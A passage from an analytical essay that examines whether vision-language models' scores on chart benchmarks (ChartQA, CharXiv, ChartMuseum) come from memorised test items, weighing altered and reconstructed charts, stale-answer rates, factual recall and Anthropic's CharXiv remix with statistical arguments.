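| ChartMuseum | Open | 27.5 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 41.0 |

The ChartQA result is good evidence that memorised answers don't account for most of these models' scores on that benchmark. If they did, accuracy would have fallen sharply when the data changed, but the commercial models lost only 3 points on average.

New data doesn't always change the right answer. If the question is "Which had more people, China or Indonesia?" and a generator assigns the populations at random, China will still be ahead in about half of the altered charts. A model that always repeated its old answer would score about 50% on that question. But numerical answers rarely stay the same, so repeating old answers couldn't produce a score near 88.6% across ChartQA.

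All fifteen models did worse on the altered charts for both ChartQA and ChartMuseum. Park and colleagues flag any model that scores lower on edited items as contaminated, so by their rule all fifteen would count. The ChartQA drops were small, and only five were statistically significant. On ChartMuseum, seven of the nine commercial models had significant drops, but none of the open models did.

On CharXiv, ten of the fifteen models did better on the altered charts than on the originals, though none of the changes was significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 66.2% to 69.7%. These results are surprising if CharXiv's answers have leaked, and Anthropic found that they had leaked into its own training data. The reconstructions help to explain why most models did better.

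### Reconstructions and repeat runs

A reconstruction shows the same data as the original, so redrawing a chart shouldn't affect a model's score much. Scores changed little on ChartQA and ChartMuseum, but on CharXiv the commercial models' average rose from 59.2% to 65.0%. When asked at what value two curves on a graph of power flows are closest together, GPT-5.4 mini answered "about 440 MW" on the original chart and the correct 200 MW on the reconstruction. The reconstruction had a higher resolution and slightly different fonts and curves.

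The reconstruction is a fairer baseline than the original because the same code draws both the reconstruction and the altered charts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's CharXiv score fell from 75.0% on the reconstructions to 69.7% on the altered charts. Across all fifteen models, the average relative change on CharXiv is +1.1% against the originals but −6.1% against the reconstructions, because cleaner drawing had hidden a small loss. The choice of baseline makes little difference on ChartQA (−4.3% against the originals and −4.5% against the reconstructions) or ChartMuseum (−18.2% and −17.1%).

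The reconstructions also test whether models had memorised answers that they could recall only from the exact original image. If they had, their scores should have dropped when the charts were redrawn with new fonts and proportions, but there is no clear sign of a drop. The test can't detect memorised answers that depend on the chart's title or the wording of the question, since neither changes.

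To see whether resolution explained the higher scores, Jiang and colleagues shrank the ChartMuseum reconstructions and tested five GPT models on them. The models averaged 51.4% on the originals and 53.5% on the full-size reconstructions. Their average on the reconstructions fell to 51.3% at three quarters of the full width and height, and to 51.1% at half. This fits the resolution explanation, but the gain that disappeared was only about 15 answers out of 710. They didn't report the same test for CharXiv, where the gain was much larger.

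They also inspected all 98 ChartMuseum reconstructions by hand. Every chart had minor differences from the original, but none had major ones. All 142 questions were still answerable, and the reviewers judged 138 to be about as difficult as before, two easier and two harder. This audit covered only the reconstructions, so it doesn't show whether the altered charts were equally difficult.

The choice of judge had little effect. Two other models regraded all 25,560 ChartMuseum answers, and each pair of judges agreed on about 98% of them.

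Models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so Jiang and colleagues ran the ChartMuseum test twice more with the five GPT models. In 321 cases in the first run, a model got the original chart right but at least one altered chart wrong. In 216 of these cases (67.3%), the same happened in both repeat runs.

That is a weak standard for calling a failure reproducible, because the model could get a different altered chart wrong each time. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each of ten charts will get at least one wrong about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The average scores are more informative. Over the three runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 69.0% on the originals and 55.8% on the altered charts. All five models did worse on the altered charts in every run, so the overall drop is not a chance result from a single run.

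### Results by question type

ChartMuseum labels each question by where its answer comes from. Text questions need only the writing on the chart, and visual questions need only its marks. Some questions can be answered from either, while synthesis questions need both. The table gives the average conditional variant accuracy for each type.

| Question type | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
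| Text | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Visual or text | 62.0% | 46.4% |
| Synthesis | 53.2% | 41.3% |
| Visual | 46.0% | 33.1% |

The gap is wider for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.2% on text questions but only 46.8% on visual ones. In one text question, the chart prints the number of seats each party holds, and the model has to find the right numbers and do a simple calculation. One altered version changed the right answer from 47 to 72, and all the models shown in the paper answered that version correctly.

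Reading printed numbers may also explain part of the high scores on altered ChartQA charts, many of which have their values written on them.

The lower scores on visual questions aren't good evidence that models memorise those questions more than text questions. Tang and colleagues had already found that every model did much worse on visual questions than on text questions with unaltered charts. A model that can barely answer a visual question may succeed on the original chart and fail on several altered ones, whether or not it has seen the benchmark.

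### Altered charts can be harder

One ChartMuseum question asks when an index of metal prices peaked. The answer on the original chart is May 2024, which is labelled on the axis. In one altered chart, the peak moves to December 2024, which has no label, so the model has to work out the month from the labels on either side. GPT-5.4 answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered November, the nearest labelled month. They found roughly the right part of the line but went wrong in working out an unlabelled month, which the original chart didn't require.

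Random data can make a question harder in other ways. One CharXiv question asks for the number of steps between two points on a staircase-shaped line. The answer is 4 on the original chart and 6 on an altered one, and more steps mean more chances to miscount. Another question asks how many bars exceed 0.25, and in the altered chart several bars end close to that value.

Changing the data can cause errors even when the right answer stays the same. On another CharXiv chart, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all correctly identified the line furthest from an axis. In an altered version, that line was still the furthest away, but all three models chose a different one. If they had been repeating a memorised answer, they would have been right.

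This may be a particular problem for questions that people wrote while looking at a specific chart. Someone is likely to ask which line fell the most when one line clearly did. With random data, two lines may fall by almost the same amount, which makes the question much harder.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) shows how much difficulty can affect accuracy when models cannot rely on memory. The researchers generated 500 simple bar charts with invented words as labels and asked two open models to read the exact values of the bars. Both models answered about 97% of 5,932 questions correctly. The researchers then changed one feature of the charts at a time and measured how often a model was right both before and after the change. This rate was about 95% for changes to a bar's height, the legend or the axis labels, but changing the scale of the vertical axis lowered it to 85.0%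 for InternVL3.5-8B and 72.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last figure implies a conditional variant accuracy of about 74% (72.0 / 97.6). That is close to the commercial models' average of 72.6% on CharXiv, but it comes from charts that no model could have memorised. Chartographer's charts also often need a new axis scale, because new values may not fit on the old one.

Editing a chart can also make questions about it easier. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested three open models on chart questions before and after several kinds of edit. Multiplying a data series by a constant, swapping two labels or changing the range of an axis shifted accuracy by no more than 2.3 points. But deleting the largest value raised accuracy by 6.9 to 12.5 points, and adding a constant to a series raised it by 3.8 to 8.4. As with Park and colleagues' edited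 images, easier questions can keep accuracy high on the edited charts even if the original test data leaked.

The ChartMuseum drop probably has more to do with difficulty than with memorised test items, because it also appears in a model older than the benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a month before ChartMuseum came out, so the model can't have memorised the benchmark's questions. Its score still fell from 50.7% to 39.2% on the altered charts, a relative drop of 22.6%, which is slightly larger than GPT-5.4's. Some of the original charts were already online, so GPT-4.1's training data may have included some of the facts in them. Even so, there is little reason to explain a similar drop in newer models differently.

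### Selecting questions by past success

We shouldn't expect conditional variant accuracy to be almost 100%, even for a model with no memorised answers. The measure includes only questions the model has already answered correctly on the original charts, but some of those answers will have been lucky, and the luck won't always repeat. Jiang and colleagues come close to treating almost 100% as the expected score when they point out that the CharXiv figure is well below 1.

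Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a 40% chance of success on each of the other 50. On the original charts, it gets the first 50 right and about 20 of the others, so its accuracy is 0.70. Conditional accuracy is measured on only those 70 questions. On altered charts of equal difficulty, the model again gets the first 50 right but only about 8 of the other 20, so its conditional accuracy is 58/70, or about 0.83. The model has memorised nothing, and its accuracy on the altered charts across all 100 questions is still 0.70.

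More generally, if *p* is the model's chance of success on a question, and this chance is the same for every version of the chart, the expected conditional accuracy is

E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = mean of *p* + (variance of *p*) / (mean of *p*).

In the example, this is 0.70 + 0.09/0.70 ≈ 0.83. It reaches 1 only if, for each question, the model is either always right or always wrong. It tends to be lower on benchmarks where models are often unsure, so it would be lower on ChartMuseum than on ChartQA even if neither had leaked.

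A related mistake affected ImageNet-v2, a replication of ImageNet, the well-known photograph benchmark for image classifiers. Models scored 11 to 14% lower on the replication than on the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that matching the new images to the originals with a noisy measure of quality had introduced a bias. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

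Researchers can test the effect of altering a chart's data by comparing two accuracies, both measured only on questions that models answered correctly with the original chart. The first is accuracy on a reconstruction, which redraws the chart with the same data, so any shortfall from 100% must come from luck or the redrawing. The second is accuracy on the altered chart. Only the difference between the two could be due to the new data.

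In the table below, the first figure comes from counts in the appendix to the Chartographer paper, pooled over all fifteen models. The second is the average of the models' conditional variant accuracies, weighted by how many originals each model got right, so that both columns cover the same answers.

| Benchmark | Correct answers on originals | Reconstruction also right | Altered charts right | Difference |
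|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 1,985 | 95.4% | 90.2% | 5.3 points |
| CharXiv | 1,102 | 82.6% | 67.0% | 15.5 points |
| ChartMuseum | 959 | 77.6% | 55.1% | 22.5 points |

About half of the shortfall on each benchmark appears even when the data is unchanged. On CharXiv, for example, the models got 33% of the altered charts wrong after answering correctly on the original, but they also got 17% wrong when the chart was reconstructed with its original data.

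The remaining differences include some luck, because the original data may have made a question easy by chance. For example, models are more likely to find the highest line on a chart if it is far above the others. The reconstruction keeps that gap, but an altered chart may not. Questions that a model got right on the original will therefore tend to become harder when the data changes.

By the same logic, questions that models got wrong on the original chart should tend to become easier, and they do. On CharXiv, models gave 1,118 wrong answers to the originals. In these cases, they got 26% right on the reconstructed charts, and the published accuracies imply that they got about 35% right on the altered charts. Memorisation can't explain this improvement, because the models had no correct answer to remember. It suggests that new data makes many individual questions easier or harder.

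We can avoid the selection problem by comparing accuracy on the reconstructions and the altered charts across all questions, including those that models originally got wrong. The commercial models' average is then lower on the altered charts by 3.6 points for ChartQA, 3.4 for CharXiv and 12.4 for ChartMuseum. If the altered charts were as difficult as the reconstructions, memorised answers and factual recall together would account for only about three or four points of the ChartQA and CharXiv scores, plus whatever they contributed where the right answer stayed the same. Testing people on both sets of charts would show whether they are equally difficult.

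## Does repeating the old answer show that a model memorised the chart?

Models' wrong answers on altered charts may suggest why they fail, which a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show. A stale answer is a wrong answer to an altered chart that repeats the model's correct answer to the original, such as "China" on the population chart after Indonesia's bar has become the taller one. If the model answers "India" instead, it has made a noisy update, meaning its answer has changed but is still wrong.

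When a model gives the old answer to an altered chart, it looks like memorisation because the altered chart no longer supports that answer. The model is shown only the altered chart, so it can't have copied the answer from the original during the test. It may have memorised the test item, but several other things could also explain the old answer, including luck.

### Stale and noisy answers on the three benchmarks

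Jiang and colleagues classified answers about Chartographer's altered charts as correct, noisy or stale, counting only questions the model had answered correctly on the original chart. The table gives the average rates in percent. The last column shows the share of wrong answers that were stale.

| Benchmark | Models | Correct | Noisy | Stale | Stale share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 92.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 7–8 |
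| ChartQA | Open | 85.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 16 |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 72.6 | 21.4 | 6.0 | 22 |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3 | 37.8 | 14.9 | 28 |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 57.9 | 32.7 | 9.4 | 22 |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0 | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27 |

Every model made more noisy updates than stale answers on every benchmark. If models mostly answered from memorised test items, we would expect the opposite. The result is particularly clear on ChartQA, where the commercial models gave stale answers for only about one altered chart in 200, and those answers may not all have come from memory.

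How often models wrongly repeat the old answer isn't the same as the share of answers they have memorised. A model may have memorised an answer and still read the chart when the two disagree, or the new data may leave the old answer correct. Jiang and colleagues include altered charts whose right answer didn't change. A wrong answer on those charts can't be a repeat of the old one, so it can only be classed as noisy.

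The method for matching answers also lowers the stale count. A model judge grades correctness, but an answer counts as stale only if its text is identical to the earlier answer after some formatting cleanup. If a model first answers "China" and then "China, with 1.34 billion", the second answer would probably count as a noisy update.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On ChartMuseum, the stale rate was 6.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.0% for LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model from 2024. On CharXiv, it ranged from 3.1% for GPT-5.4 to 23.0% for InternVL3-8B. Weak models give more stale answers partly because they give more wrong answers of every kind, so the share of their errors that are stale is a better guide to whether something is pulling them towards the old answer.

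### How often chance repeats the old answer

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers and the right one has changed. That leaves *k* − 1 wrong answers, one of which is the old answer. A model that picks a wrong answer at random will repeat the old one with probability

1 / (*k* − 1).

When a question has two options and the right answer has changed, the share of errors that repeat the old answer is always 1, even if the model guesses at random. For example, if the question is "Which had more people, China or Indonesia?" and the right answer has changed from China to Indonesia, the only possible wrong answer is China.

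The expected share is lower when some of the altered charts keep the old answer. If the new answers are spread evenly over the *k* options, the right answer changes in (*k* − 1)/*k* of the charts. If the model is equally likely to make a mistake on any of the charts, the share of its errors that are stale is

(*k* − 1)/*k* × 1/(*k* − 1) = 1/*k*.

| Possible answers | Stale share if the right answer always changes | Stale share if new answers are spread evenly |
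|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% |

On ChartMuseum, about 22% of the commercial models' errors were stale (0.094/0.421). If a typical question has about five plausible answers, between 20% and 25% of random errors would be stale, so the overall rate can be explained without memorisation. Five is a reasonable number for a question that asks which of several lines or categories is the largest.

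When a question asks for a number and offers no answer choices, a model is unlikely to repeat the old answer by chance. If the tallest bar shows 1.34 billion on the original chart and 0.92 billion on the altered one, a model that misreads the altered bar might answer 0.9, 0.95 or 1.1 billion, but it has little reason to answer exactly 1.34 billion. Even a 10% rate of repeating the old answer would be far above chance on questions like this.

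An overall rate of 22% could therefore result from very different behaviour. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 22 are stale. If 66 of the errors are on three-option questions and the rest are on numerical ones, chance alone would produce 22 stale answers, all on the three-option questions. But if the errors are split evenly between ten-option and numerical questions, chance would produce only about five, and the other 17 would need another explanation.

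A breakdown by answer type would separate these cases. Jiang and colleagues report results by the kind of reasoning a question requires, but not by whether the answer is a name, a count or a measured value. For each answer type, researchers could compare the observed share of stale answers with the share expected by chance, using only charts where the right answer changed. Stale numerical answers with several digits would most strongly suggest memorisation.

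Even this comparison would be imperfect, because models don't choose wrong answers at random. The data generators have to keep values plausible for the subject, so a country that was the largest on the original chart may often be second largest on an altered one. A model that confuses the two tallest bars would give a stale answer more often than the formula predicts. When a question asks for a measured value, wrong answers tend to be close to the new value, so a misreading is likely to produce the stale answer only if the value hardly changed.

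The two-option problem seriously affects *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark of edited images. It paired original charts, tables, maps and other pictures with hand-edited versions and asked yes/no questions about them. If a model was right about the original and gave the same, now wrong, answer to the edited version, the benchmark's decision tree classified the error as stored knowledge overriding the image.

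When an edit changes the right answer from "yes" to "no", the only definite wrong answer is "yes", which is also the old answer. A model that can't read the edited chart will therefore appear to rely on memory whenever it answers "yes". In one example, Delaware and Arizona have swapped places on a map. GPT-4V still gave the answer that fits the real map, and it had given the same answer without a map. Geographic knowledge is a plausible cause, but a model that guessed would produce the same pattern fairly often.

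### The written explanations

Jiang and colleagues also asked whether models reuse their earlier reasoning when they give stale answers. They took every stale answer from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ChartMuseum, and an equal number of noisy updates. For each, they compared the explanation the model wrote for the altered chart with the one it wrote for the original, giving 504 comparisons.

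GPT-4.1 mini scored each pair of explanations from 0 to 100 on how much the second repeated the first's specific claims about the chart. Its input contained the question and both explanations, but not the final answers or any label for the type of error.

| Model | Claim reuse, stale | Claim reuse, noisy | Similar method, stale | Similar method, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 59.2 | 93.1 | 80.5 |
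| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 57.8 | 88.8 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 65.7 | 90.2 | 80.2 |

The main example is a ChartMuseum chart that shows activities as coloured bands along an age axis. Red bands are "Time Wasters", and the question asks which of them lasts longest. The right answer on the original chart is Watching TV. In an altered version, another activity lasts longest, but all three models still answered Watching TV.

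GPT-5.4's two explanations were almost identical. Both said that Watching TV covers the widest range of ages, beginning in early childhood, and lasts longer than Video Games or Going to Concerts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also said both times that TV lasts from early childhood to age 32. Jiang and colleagues point out that these claims fit the original chart better than the altered one, which they consider consistent with possible memorisation.

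The models' answers changed between the two charts, and these changes don't fit simple recitation very well. Claude put the start of Watching TV at age 1–2 on the original and 3–4 on the altered chart, while Gemini moved it from about 6 to about 4. Both named three red activities on the altered chart after naming two on the original. The models may instead have looked at each chart and estimated the bands badly, as the bands have irregular shapes and no marked ends. The altered chart also looks much like the original.

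Chance and common sense could also explain why a model repeats the old answer. Each model considered three activities on the altered chart, two of them wrong, so a random error would match the old answer half the time. Watching TV is also the obvious guess for someone who can't see the chart, since people do it at almost every age.

A more general problem with the high claim-reuse scores is that an explanation has to support its answer. Two explanations for "Watching TV" will both claim that TV lasts longest, while explanations for different answers can't agree on that point. The judge didn't see the final answers, but the explanations usually make them obvious. A gap of 20 to 30 points between stale and noisy answers could therefore come mostly from the stale answers matching the old ones.

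A better control would use altered charts where the model gives the old answer and it is still correct. The model's explanations would again support the same answer for both charts, but it would not be justifying an error. If these explanations also scored about 87 for claim reuse, the high scores for stale answers would not be evidence of memory. A much lower score would strengthen the case that the model reused information.

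Jiang and colleagues write that neither the stale answers nor the similar explanations establish memorisation, because both could also result from random variation, the altered charts being harder, misreading or other reasoning errors. Noisy updates are equally ambiguous, because a model may have tried to read the new data and failed, or may never have used it properly.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

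Apart from chance, at least four things can make a model repeat an old answer. All four would lead it to answer "China" on the altered population chart, but they would produce different results in other tests.

| Explanation | Why the model answers "China" | Prediction that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a small change | The new chart looks roughly like one where China is ahead | Stale answers become rarer as the difference between the bars grows, even with invented names |
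| Factual recall | The model knows that China has more people | Stale answers appear on brand-new charts of known facts, and disappear when invented names replace the real ones |
| Default answer | "China" is a common answer to questions about large populations | The model also answers "China" on other charts of this kind where it was never right |
| Memorisation | The model stored the benchmark's question and answer | Stale answers appear on leaked items, but not on similar charts newer than the training data |

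The comparison with newer charts is especially useful because memorised test items can't explain stale answers on those charts. To estimate the effect of memorisation, researchers would need to subtract the rate of stale answers on new charts from the rate on old ones. The new charts would also have to be about as difficult as the old ones and cover equally well-known facts.

### Missing a small change

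A model may read only the rough shape of a chart. If so, it will give the same answer to the original and altered charts when their rough shapes match. This isn't a failure to notice a change in the ordinary sense, because the model has no original chart to compare with the altered one.

A CharXiv figure in Chartographer may be an example. The question asks in which subplot every bar without an "(A)" label is smaller than its labelled partner. Altering the chart changes the right answer from "Biotic resources" to "Abiotic resources". Commercial models that had answered the original correctly gave stale answers to 48% of the altered charts and noisy ones to 14%. A model has to check every pair of bars to answer correctly, because a single pair can rule out a subplot that otherwise looks right.

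A pattern in the image can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When five commercial models counted the marks in that cell, 56.02% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern. The grids were new, so the models had no stored answer and apparently inferred the number from the neighbouring cells.

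A model could also give the old answer about an altered line chart without having seen either version before. If the original followed a smooth trend and one month in the altered version breaks it, a model that fills in the value it expects from the trend will give the original chart's answer.

### Factual recall

Tests on pictures of familiar things provide the clearest evidence that a model's prior knowledge can override what an image shows. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. It asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to count the parts and choose from four options.

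The models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. About 77% of the models' errors on the edited images gave the usual number. That number was one of three wrong options, so random errors would have given it about a third of the time.

Models tend strongly towards the known answer in CounterCount, where the number of options is fixed. The ChartMuseum rate of 22% is much lower, but the two aren't directly comparable because ChartMuseum's questions don't have a fixed number of options. Many charts also show facts that models are unlikely to know. Nearly every document that mentions how many wheels a car has gives the number as four, whereas few documents mention which metal price peaked in May 2024.

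The models in CounterCount can't have memorised these items, since the images were newly generated. Replacing the subject's name with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the models apparently recognised the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on the edited images by 4.3 points. So did warning the models that some images had been altered. These gains are small, but they suggest that recognising the subject contributes to the error.

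Models gave the usual number in 64–67% of answers when the edit removed a part, compared with 22–36% when it added one. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one. If so, a model's knowledge affects its answer most when the visual evidence is easy to miss, and the explanations in the table above can apply at the same time.

Vo and colleagues found an even stronger effect in 2025. The five models they tested answered every question about the unedited images correctly, but averaged only 17.05% on edited images of animals, logos, flags, game boards and similar subjects. The expected but wrong answer made up 75.70% of all their answers, or about nine in ten of their errors. Removing or changing the background cut that rate to 35.12%. A chart's title and labels may have an effect similar to the background's.

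There is less evidence of this kind for charts. *Chart-HQA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer to a question about countries' land areas whether it was given the original chart, a version with China's and the USA's areas swapped, or no chart at all. The model seems to have recalled a fact about the countries, but one example can't rule out that it had memorised the ChartQA item.

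For Chart-HQA's main test, Chen and colleagues left the charts unchanged and added an assumption to each question, such as supposing that one of the values had doubled. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.7% on ChartQA to 62.52%. But the test doesn't measure how often models repeat the old answer, and the new questions require an extra step, so accuracy could fall even if a model never relied on memory. In one of the paper's examples, the assumption makes no difference to the answer. GPT-4o correctly kept its original answer of 51%, while three other models were misled by the assumption and changed theirs.

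Hong and colleagues found signs of recall when they tested GPT-4 and Gemini on redrawn charts with random data. Removing the context from the charts tended to improve the models' scores, especially GPT-4's. Having less information should normally make a question harder, so the context may have been prompting the models to recall facts that the new data contradicted. Both models are old, and *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) cites later work suggesting that models have become better at reading charts.

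In a pilot with the original charts, GPT-4 consistently gave the published answers to some questions. Hong and colleagues thought it might have seen the test or learned the facts elsewhere. But those answers were correct, so GPT-4 may have read some of them from the charts.

Factual recall can cause errors even when the model doesn't have to read an image. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) gave models text tables of football data in two versions, the original and one with changed facts, such as a club's country or a player's birthplace. They wrote 214 matched pairs of questions and told the models to use only the tables.

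| Type of question | GPT-5.4 Mini, original data | GPT-5.4 Mini, changed data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value in one table | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Following a link between tables | 94.94% | 84.81% | 10.13 points |
| Linking tables and comparing or ordering records | 77.03% | 58.11% | 18.92 points |

GPT-5.4 Mini had no trouble reporting a false fact that it could read from a single table. Its accuracy fell only when it had to combine information from several places. It may have lost track of the data and answered with something it learned in training, rather than reading the right value and rejecting it. The same could happen on a complex chart, particularly when a question requires several steps.

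Wang and Liu read some of the models' explanations and found that many relied on real-world knowledge. But they haven't yet checked how often the wrong answers match the original data, so these gaps don't show how often the models repeat the old answer. They plan to make that comparison, and to ask the questions without tables to see which facts the models can supply without them.

### Default answers

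A default answer is one that a model tends to give to a class of questions. If the original question happened to have that answer, the model can appear to have memorised the item.

For *DynaMath*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote programs that generate different versions of 501 maths questions, most with a new picture each time. One question asks for the period of a wave shown in a graph. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept answering 2π, even when the period was π or 4π. Zou and colleagues call this memorisation, and found it in about seven (4.1%) of the 171 questions the model got wrong.

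But 2π is the period of the ordinary sine wave, which appears in many textbooks, so a model could learn to associate wave graphs with 2π without having seen this question. In the terms used here, 2π would then be a default answer. Figure-reading errors were also much more common, accounting for 33.1% of the failures Zou and colleagues analysed.

Another of their examples fits the same explanation. They showed GPT-4o graphs of the function |*x* − *a*|, which has a sharp corner at *x* = *a*, and asked whether it was differentiable at *x* = 0. In most versions where the corner was elsewhere, GPT-4o still said the corner was at zero. Textbooks usually draw it there, because the standard example is |*x*|.

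Chart questions probably have defaults too. A model might answer "2020" when asked when unemployment peaked, or "oil" when asked for the largest slice of an energy chart, whatever the chart shows. To test this, researchers could collect many charts of the same type whose original answers differ. A default would produce the same wrong answer on all of them, even those for which it was never correct, while a memorised answer should appear only on the chart it came from.

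### Memorised test items

The clearest sign of memorisation would be a model repeating specific, obscure answers on leaked charts but not on equally difficult charts from after its training. No published result on chart benchmarks meets this standard, but Chartographer's results allow a rougher comparison between models released before and after ChartMuseum.

The table uses the published rates for seven commercial models on ChartMuseum. It leaves out the two Gemini 2.5 models because Google released versions of them before and after the benchmark appeared.

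| Model | Released | Stale answers | Stale share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Before ChartMuseum | 13.5% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | Before ChartMuseum | 12.8% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Before ChartMuseum | 6.1% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | After ChartMuseum | 7.3% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After ChartMuseum | 6.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | After ChartMuseum | 9.1% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | After ChartMuseum | 10.0% | 25% |

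On average, stale answers made up about 22% of errors for the older models, whose training data can't have included the ChartMuseum questions, and 21% for the newer ones, which could have seen them. If memorised items caused many of the stale answers, the newer models should repeat old answers more often, but they don't. Since the older models can't have memorised the questions, chance, misreading, known facts and defaults are enough to produce rates this high.

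This comparison has only seven models, and the newer ones may not have trained on ChartMuseum either. The result is evidence against memorised benchmark questions as the main cause, but it can't rule out that the models memorised the charts themselves, some of which were online before the benchmark.

The CharXiv results are similar. In a search reported for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found most of the CharXiv question-answer pairs it checked in its training corpus. Two earlier models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, may have been trained on fewer of the pairs. They gave stale answers to only 4.8% and 4.1% of CharXiv's altered charts, compared with an average of 6.0% for commercial models. These low rates give no sign that leaked answers often override what the models see in the chart.

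## Do scores fall on rewritten or unpublished charts?

Anthropic found most of the CharXiv question-answer pairs it checked for in its own training corpus. It then rewrote some of the items by hand to see whether scores would fall. In the new set, which Anthropic calls a remix, the question or image is changed so that the item has a different answer but is about as difficult as the original. A model that relies on memorised answers should score lower on the remix than on the original items.

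### Anthropic's remix of CharXiv

Anthropic's team changed either the question or the image for 100 CharXiv Reasoning items. In its examples, one new question asks for a different label on the chart, and another asks for the second-lowest series instead of the second-highest. On the chart of four countries' populations, the second change would make the answer the United States instead of India. A model that had memorised "India" would be wrong, but one that compares the bars should find either country about equally easily.

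The team tested Claude Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, all at high reasoning settings. All three scored higher on the remix than on the matching originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination probably did not contribute meaningfully to Mythos Preview's CharXiv score.

Anthropic published the scores as a bar chart. *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the system card, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the remix. A single run on exactly 100 questions can't produce either percentage, but they could come from 84 and 86 correct answers out of 101, or from averages over several runs. Either way, the difference is about two questions.

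On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, Anthropic could check the answers themselves for memorisation. An auditing model compared each repair with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised that solution, using signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the problems it had flagged. Mythos Preview kept a large lead over earlier models, though the results were consistent with it having memorised some of the harder problems.

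This doesn't work for charts because the answers are too short. A model that has memorized "India" gives the same answer as one that reads it off the chart, so the test has to change the question or the image.

### What 100 questions can detect

Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering any question correctly, and we test it on two unrelated sets of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.0 points. The scores could easily differ by almost 10 points by chance, so a five-point effect of memorisation might not show up.

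The remix does better than this because its questions come in pairs. A chart that is hard to read will usually be hard in both versions, so much of the variation cancels out. Only the questions that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other affect the difference. If *b* is the number it gets right only on the original, *c* is the number it gets right only on the remix, and *n* is the number of pairs, then

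difference = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The table shows how precise a two-point rise on 100 pairs would be.

| Right only on the original | Right only on the remix | 95% range for the true change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2.8 to +6.8 points |
| 6 | 8 | −5.3 to +9.3 points |
| 12 | 14 | −8.0 to +12.0 points |

The last row is about what we would expect if pairing didn't help at all. Anthropic doesn't report how many answers changed between the two versions. When Jiang and colleagues redrew CharXiv charts with their original data for Chartographer, about 17% of the models' right answers became wrong and 26% of their wrong answers became right. At 85% accuracy, those rates would mean about 18 answers in 100 switched between right and wrong. The models they tested were weaker than Mythos Preview and probably less consistent, so the middle row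 is a reasonable guess for the remix. If that guess is right, the result can't exclude a true drop of about five points.

We can also work out how much memorisation would cause a drop of that size. Suppose a model can answer a share *p* of the questions by reading the charts and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*. Its score on the originals is *p* + *m*(1 − *p*), and its score on an equally hard remix is *p*. The table assumes a score of 83.2% on the originals.

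| Answers memorised | Score from reading alone | Points added by memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.3% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 77.6% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 66.4% | 16.8 |

If the remix was as difficult as the originals, its result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview hadn't memorised half of the answers. It is weaker evidence that the model hadn't memorised a quarter of them, and it can't rule out that the model had memorised a tenth.

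The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all three would rise one time in eight. The models also answered the same questions, so if the rewriting made those questions slightly easier, all three scores would tend to rise.

Rewriting all 1,000 of CharXiv's validation questions would take a lot of work, but it would reduce the margin of error to about 2.3 points, assuming that answers changed at the rate in the middle row. Another option is to compare a model's score on the existing validation questions, whose answers are public, with its score on the 1,323 test questions, whose answers are private. For a model that scores about 86%, the margin of error would be roughly 2.9 points. Nobody would have to write new questions, but someone with the private answers would have to do the marking, and the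 settings would have to be the same for both sets.

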